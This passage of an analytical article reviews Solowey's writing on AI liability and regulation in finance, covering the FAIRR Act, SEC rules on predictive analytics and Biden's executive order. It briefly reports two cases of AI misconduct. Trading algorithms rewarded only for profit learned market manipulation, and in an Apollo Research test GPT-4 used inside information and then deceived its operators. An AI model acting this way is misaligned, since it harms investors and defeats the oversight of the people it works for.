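Solowey mentions the exception for reasonable preventive steps once, near the beginning of the article, and then argues mostly against "universal" or "uniform" liability, which the bill did not propose. He also cites Gensler for the view that the bill would impose strict liability, meaning liability without fault. Gensler's footnote does call it "essentially" strict liability, but the same sentence includes the exception. According to Rauterberg, the exception would in effect replace the intent requirement with a negligence standard.

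That is close to what Solowey accepted in 2023, when he praised the common law for protecting developers who take as much care as a reasonable programmer would. A careful provider could also escape liability under the bill. It would not have to guard against every possible violation, because what counts as a reasonable step would presumably depend on cost and on how much the provider knew about its customers. This answers much of the argument about least-cost avoiders.

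Section 7 still differs from ordinary negligence law, in which the injured person has to prove carelessness. Its structure suggests that the deployer would have to prove it had taken care. A deployer who failed to prove this would also be treated as having intended a fraud, which is much more serious than carelessness. And the bill had no equivalent of Solowey's question about what the developer had authorized the model to do. His article would have been stronger if he had opposed the bill on these grounds while accepting its basic standard.

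### Violations that nobody intended

Solowey's 2024 article is mainly about a user who prompts a model to break the law. Legal writers have since paid more attention to software that breaks the law without being asked. Rauterberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, describes simulated stock-market experiments that partly inspired the FAIRR Act. He and his colleagues trained trading algorithms by rewarding them for profit alone. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the day's average trade price, weighted by trade size.

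Say the contract is to sell a million shares at that average price. If the algorithm buys heavily and pushes the average up by 10 cents, it earns an extra $100,000 on the contract. If it loses $30,000 on the purchases, it is still $70,000 ahead. The researchers' algorithms learned this kind of strategy without instruction, under two different training methods. A human who did it deliberately would probably be guilty of manipulation. Other traders in the simulation gained from the algorithm's losing trades, so they had little reason to complain. The losses fell mainly on outsiders with money tied to the benchmark.

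It was only a simulation, but it exposes a gap in Solowey's defense of intent requirements. The programmer wanted profit and the algorithm has no intent a court would recognize, so nobody may be liable under a law that requires intent. His agency rules from 2023 might work better, since a court could ask whether the algorithm was trading within its owner's authority.

In *Artificial Insider*, a 2026 student article from Georgetown's law school, Manabat discusses a test by the AI safety group Apollo Research in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used inside information and then deceived its operators about it. Manabat found no statute or SEC rule specifically on insider trading by AI, and advised brokers and investment advisers to adopt their own policies. The FAIRR Act would have accepted such policies as evidence of reasonable steps.

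In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri, a graduate law student at NYU, agrees with Solowey that blanket liability for conduct nobody could foresee would discourage innovation, but thinks the intent requirement suits AI badly. Choudhuri proposes a sliding scale. A company that let an autonomous system prepare the documents for a stock market listing without meaningful safeguards would be strictly liable. One that used AI to help draft routine reports under close human supervision would be liable only if there was intent. The advantage is that liability would depend on how much control people kept, but companies would still have to guess where they fell on the scale.

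The problem also resembles one Solowey encountered in DeFi, where there may be no operator to regulate. Hall (2026) calls it "the vanishing defendant" in *Agentic AI And Securities Law* and treats US crypto regulation as a cautionary tale for AI agents.

### The bill's return

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing in January 2024, according to *FAIRR Act* (2023) on the legislative tracker LegiScan, but the bill went no further and expired when that Congress ended. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on August 6, 2026, and it went to the same committee.

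According to *FAIRR Act*, a summary by the bill tracker PRIA, the new bill would require the SEC to write rules within 180 days on how stock issuers, brokers, dealers and some other market participants control their AI. The rules would cover testing, monitoring and human oversight, and the bill would make clear that using AI does not exempt anyone from securities law. The summary doesn't mention a presumption of intent. If the sponsors have dropped it, they have moved toward Solowey's view that the financial firm is usually better able than the AI company to prevent a violation.

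Congress is divided on AI liability more broadly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would set a single federal standard for AI liability in professional work. According to PYMNTS, she argued that developers currently face legal risk even when trained, licensed professionals use their tools responsibly. In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

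Senator Mark Warner has meanwhile supported an idea similar to the one in Solowey's 2023 essay. In a June 2026 letter to the Treasury, published by his office as *Ahead of Hearing with Secretary Bessent, Warner Encourages Treasury to Better Understand* (2026), he wrote that AI agents in finance should owe their principals a duty of loyalty "like that of other fiduciaries." Later that month he released a draft bill on AI agents that deal with large online platforms for their users. The draft would bar an agent and its provider from benefiting the agent at the user's expense, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

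Unlike Solowey, Warner would require these agents and their providers to first register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. This may be more workable than the registration Solowey had in mind in 2023, because it would cover only agents that act for users on platforms with at least 50 million US customers, and those platforms could presumably block unregistered agents. It would also give injured users an identifiable party to complain against, usually one with some money to compensate them.

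## Disputes with the SEC and the White House over AI in finance

Solowey's essay on AI advisers was mostly about products that barely existed yet. Less than three months later, on July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed rules for software that brokers and investment advisers were already using. The rules dealt with conflicts of interest in "predictive data analytics", a label that covered both AI and much simpler tools. Solowey spent the rest of the year criticizing this and other federal plans for AI in finance, and developed some general tests for when the technology needs new rules.

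### The SEC's predictive data analytics proposal

The proposal covered almost any algorithm, model or similar method that a firm used with investors to predict or guide their behavior or results. Read literally, that includes a spreadsheet that forecasts returns. Firms would have had to evaluate these tools for conflicts of interest, which existed whenever a tool took the firm's interests into account. If a conflict put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to "eliminate or neutralize" it, according to *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use* (2025), an article from Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents investors. Firms would also have had to write new internal procedures and log their uses of the technology for the SEC to review, as the policy magazine City Journal complained.

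A brokerage app might have room on its home screen for one of two similar funds. Each year, Fund A pays the brokerage 0.5% of what customers invest and Fund B pays 0.1%, so a customer who invests $10,000 brings in $50 from Fund A or $10 from Fund B. Across 200,000 such customers, the difference is $8 million a year. A model trained to maximize the brokerage's revenue will learn which customers are likely to click on Fund A, and when. Under the proposal, the brokerage would have had to take its revenue out of the model's goal or correct for it in some other way.

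Brokers already had to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommended an investment. The proposal would also have covered app features such as notifications and lists of popular shares, which can encourage trading without being recommendations in the legal sense.

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest in US securities law is to tell the customer about it, but the SEC doubted that this would be enough. An app can contact someone many times a day and learn from each response what makes that person trade, so a full disclosure would be long, technical and soon out of date. Some models are also "black boxes" whose developers can't explain a particular output, so a firm may be unable to disclose a bias because it hasn't found it.

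In December 2023, Gensler described bias and conflicts of interest as "micro"-level dangers of AI, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023), which covers securities regulation. He was more worried that AI would make the financial system more fragile if many firms relied on the same models and made the same mistake at once, a concern he had raised in a speech that July. The proposal dealt only with conflicts of interest.

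### The argument for disclosure

Solowey replied on the Cato Institute's blog on July 31, five days after the SEC acted, with *The Untested Assumptions in SEC Chair Gensler's Pivot to AI*. He later cited the post to support a point Schulp had made to the SEC in 2021, that regulators should ask whether a technology really changes the character of the activity before they assume it creates new risks.

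*Don't Trust the SEC's Techno-Pessimists on AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, defends disclosure at more length. It opens with a line from venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". It isn't clear whether Solowey wrote the commentary, though its points about what AI could do for customers closely match his own. The commentary argues that AI can't create a new kind of conflict of interest, because salespeople, such as those selling cars, always want to sell, and better software doesn't change that. It also questions whether AI-driven marketing is as persuasive as the SEC feared, since people often ignore online ads.

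According to the commentary, a customer doesn't need to know how a black-box model chose a product, because the broker's interest shows in which product appears on the screen. People can understand that a broker earns more from one fund than another, just as they can understand that nicotine is addictive without studying biochemistry. An app could label the fund, much as websites label ads "Sponsored".

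Disclosure works for part of the problem. The brokerage in the example knows what each fund pays it, however obscure its model is, and could tell the customer in one sentence. But she still wouldn't know how hard the model was pushing Fund A, or that it had learned to show her the fund on days when she was likely to buy on impulse. She sees only her own screen, so someone would have to compare what thousands of customers saw with what the brokerage earned to find the pattern, which is a good reason to make firms keep records. The nicotine comparison also supports the other side, because Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in the 1960s and still went on to ban cigarette ads from radio and television.

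### Solowey's tests for new rules

Solowey set out his own position most fully in the Law360 article of September 2023. He went through that year's statements, guidance and proposals from eight federal bodies, including the SEC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, and found five aims that came up repeatedly:

- Competence: AI tools should suit their purpose and their users, and give reliable answers.
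- Data protection: firms should guard both the personal data that trains a model and the data that customers type into it.
- Bias: models should not repeat unlawful discrimination from past data. This includes neutral practices that exclude a protected group disproportionately.
- Duties to customers: firms should still meet their duties of loyalty, care and fair dealing when software does the work.
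- Transparency: firms should be able to account for what their models do, which is hard with a black box.

Solowey doesn't object to these aims in themselves, but he argues that regulators tend to mistake old risks for new ones. He wants them to check first whether AI has changed the risk. In his view, an app that reaches more people more often isn't necessarily more dangerous in any one interaction. He also argues that if the law tolerates some bad predictions from human advisers, it should start by tolerating some from software. He thinks regulators who believe that scale itself is a danger should still explain why existing rules can't address it.

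He is right about the single contact, but a customer's risk adds up over many contacts. Suppose each contact has a 1% chance of leading to a bad trade. A human broker who calls four times a year gives the customer about a 4% chance of at least one bad trade that year. An app that sends a notification on each of 250 trading days raises that chance to about 92%. The software may also become more persuasive as it learns, which would make each contact riskier. On existing rules, the SEC could point to the notifications that fell outside a broker's duty on recommendations. Under Solowey's approach, regulators could easily miss the risk Gensler feared from shared models, since no individual customer's dealings need look any riskier than before.

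He also wants remedies to be "surgical", and the SEC's proposal looks bad by that standard because it defined the technology so broadly that a spreadsheet might count. If the worry was software that learns to exploit customers, the SEC could have limited the rule to tools that adapt to individual customers or that firms train on their own revenue.

Finally, he wants regulators to weigh the benefits a rule might prevent as heavily as the risks. The CFPB had warned in a report that chatbots could shut out customers with limited English. Solowey expected the opposite from LLMs, which can answer in more languages than a typical call center and adjust an explanation to the customer's education. He also quoted Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who said in a speech on bias in lending that machine learning could extend credit to people who can't otherwise get it.

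*The SEC’s misguided attempt to regulate AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, also criticizes the SEC for not estimating any benefits from its rule or fully analyzing the alternatives. That is a serious failing in a rule that would have imposed costs on so many firms. But Solowey doesn't estimate the lost benefits of AI either. His examples show that AI could help customers, but not how much of that help a rule on conflicts of interest would have blocked. A brokerage could still have offered a chatbot in Spanish, as long as it didn't put the brokerage's revenue ahead of the customer.

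### An antibiotic from a black box

Solowey used an example from medicine to show the harm a blunt remedy might do. In 2020, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a black-box model to find halicin, a powerful new antibiotic. They didn't need to know why the model had picked the molecule, because they could test whether it killed bacteria. A rule against models that nobody can explain might have prevented the discovery. Solowey thinks financial predictions can be tested in the same way, so regulators should judge a model's output and not regulate its inner workings.

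It's a good argument against banning black boxes, but the SEC had proposed only that firms look for conflicts and deal with the harmful ones. The example also comes from one of the most heavily regulated areas of science. A drug company must show that a new antibiotic is safe and effective before selling it, and nobody was suggesting anything so strict for brokers' software.

Investment results are also much noisier than bacteria in a dish. If a model's picks beat the market by a true average of 2 percentage points a year, but the yearly margin typically varies by 10 points either way, the uncertainty in the measured average after *n* years is about 10/√*n* points. It would take 100 years for that uncertainty to shrink to 1 point, which would put the 2-point advantage two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. A fund that makes thousands of small trades a day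 can learn much faster, and Solowey's source for this point is a book about such a fund, Jim Simons's Renaissance Technologies. Someone saving for retirement doesn't trade often enough to do the same.

Judging outcomes would work better for bias and conflicts of interest. A regulator can compare a lender's approval rates for different groups, or check how often an app promotes the funds that pay it most, without examining the model. Solowey's approach could therefore support quite active supervision if firms kept the necessary data.

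### When new technology does justify new guidance

In a footnote, Solowey accepts that a new technology can sometimes require new rules or guidance. As a rule of thumb, he considers this most appropriate when the technology reduces a risk, so that old rules no longer fit, and not when it only expands a business whose risks are well understood. He cites his CoinDesk article with Schulp on decentralized exchanges, where custody rules are one example.

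The footnote reconciles his crypto work, in which he asked Congress for new rules, with his AI work, in which he mostly told regulators to wait. But it favors looser rules. It treats new technology as a reason to loosen rules when the technology removes a danger, but Solowey gives no example of a technology that defeats an old safeguard and so calls for tighter ones. The SEC was arguing that technology had done this to disclosure. It may have been wrong, but a fair test would have to allow for that possibility.

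### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 30, 2023. The order ran to nearly 20,000 words and covered subjects from biosecurity to government hiring. Solowey responded that week on the Cato Institute's site, concentrating on the passages about finance.

The order required the Treasury to report on how financial institutions should handle cybersecurity risks specific to AI, and the housing department to issue guidance on tenant screening and on advertising by algorithm. Its instructions to most financial regulators were vaguer. It "encouraged" the CFPB and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring firms to check certain models for bias, such as those that appraise homes or decide who gets a loan. It also encouraged independent agencies, including the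 SEC and the Fed, to consider using their powers against fraud, discrimination, threats to privacy and risks to financial stability.

Solowey objected that the order gave regulators no method for confirming that AI had created a new risk or increased an existing one, or for calculating what a rule would cost. He feared that without one, they would read the order as an instruction to "hurry up and regulate". He wanted them to ask first whether their existing powers covered the problem, and then whether using those powers made sense.

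A supporter of the order could reply that the soft wording was deliberate. Presidents have limited control over independent agencies, so they can do little more than encourage them by order, and an agency that has to "consider" a rule can still decide against it. Much of the order also called for reports, which can help show whether a risk is real. Solowey acknowledged the emphasis on studies and made his warning conditional on how agencies read their instructions. The SEC's proposal, his main example of overreach, came three months before the order, so the order can't have caused it.

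Solowey said much less about the parts of the order that concerned the most powerful AI systems. The order directed the Commerce Department to make developers of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, report their activities to the government. Cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Solowey described both requirements and noted only that they might affect some financial companies. His known work comes no closer to frontier-model safety than this, except for the remarks on alignment and superintelligence at the end of his May 2023 essay. He doesn't appear to have published anything that deals directly with catastrophic risk from AI.

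The post ended with an invitation to an online panel on November 16. The Cato Institute's announcement, *Being Predictive*, describes AI as a technology that finance has used for decades and predicts that the treatment of financial AI will affect technology in general. Solowey and Schulp appeared with Amy Caiazza, who led the fintech practice at the law firm Wilson Sonsini; Daniel Gorfine, who ran the firm Gattaca Horizons; and Nathaniel Hoopes, who handled public policy at the AI lending company Upstart. The panel included nobody from the SEC or an investors' group, the people most likely to defend the proposal.

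### The SEC changes course

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In March, Commissioner Hester Peirce, who had opposed the analytics proposal from the start, asked participants at an SEC roundtable on AI how the agency could avoid stifling innovation or letting the worst cases of misuse shape its rules (Peirce 2025).

The SEC then withdrew the proposal as of June 17, 2025, along with 13 others, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). The agency said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would issue a new proposal if it returned to the subject. Solowey had wanted this result, but there is no evidence that he caused it. The proposal had many other opponents, and most observers already doubted that the new commissioners would adopt the 14 proposals, according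 to Proskauer's *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*.

Paul Atkins, who succeeded Gensler as chairman, has since made an argument much like Solowey's. Atkins (2026), in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, warned that the SEC can smother innovation when it is too slow, too rigid, or "too inclined to treat novelty as ...". He cited the agency's handling of electronic trading in the late 1990s as a better response. Regulation ATS, which Solowey and Schulp had wanted to adapt for crypto exchanges, dates from that period.

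Investor advocates still want the SEC to do more about AI. The agency's Investor Advisory Committee recommended rules on what companies must disclose about AI, but Atkins and Peirce were skeptical, according to Intelligize's *SEC Committee Push for AI Disclosures Sparks Regulatory Deja Vu*. These disclosures would tell shareholders how AI affects a company's business, whereas the earlier dispute concerned brokers' conflicts. Still, the Cato Institute had presented disclosure as the sensible alternative in 2023, and two years later the SEC's leaders were wary of requiring that too. The agency's draft strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 makes only a brief commitment to using AI responsibly in its own work, a missed opportunity according to Cohen Milstein's *The SEC Can and Should Use AI to Create a Fairer Market*.

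### Latest work and present post

Solowey's latest dated article on AI appears to be his April 2024 article against the FAIRR Act. His later work at Cato was mainly about crypto and banking. On September 16, 2024, for instance, he discussed the Federal Reserve's treatment of financial innovators with Caitlin Long, head of Custodia Bank, in the Cato Podcast episode *When the Fed Hates Your Financial Innovation*.

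Solowey had left the Cato Institute by February 2026, according to its website. Author bios elsewhere still list him there, but they are probably out of date. He does not seem to have publicly announced a new job.
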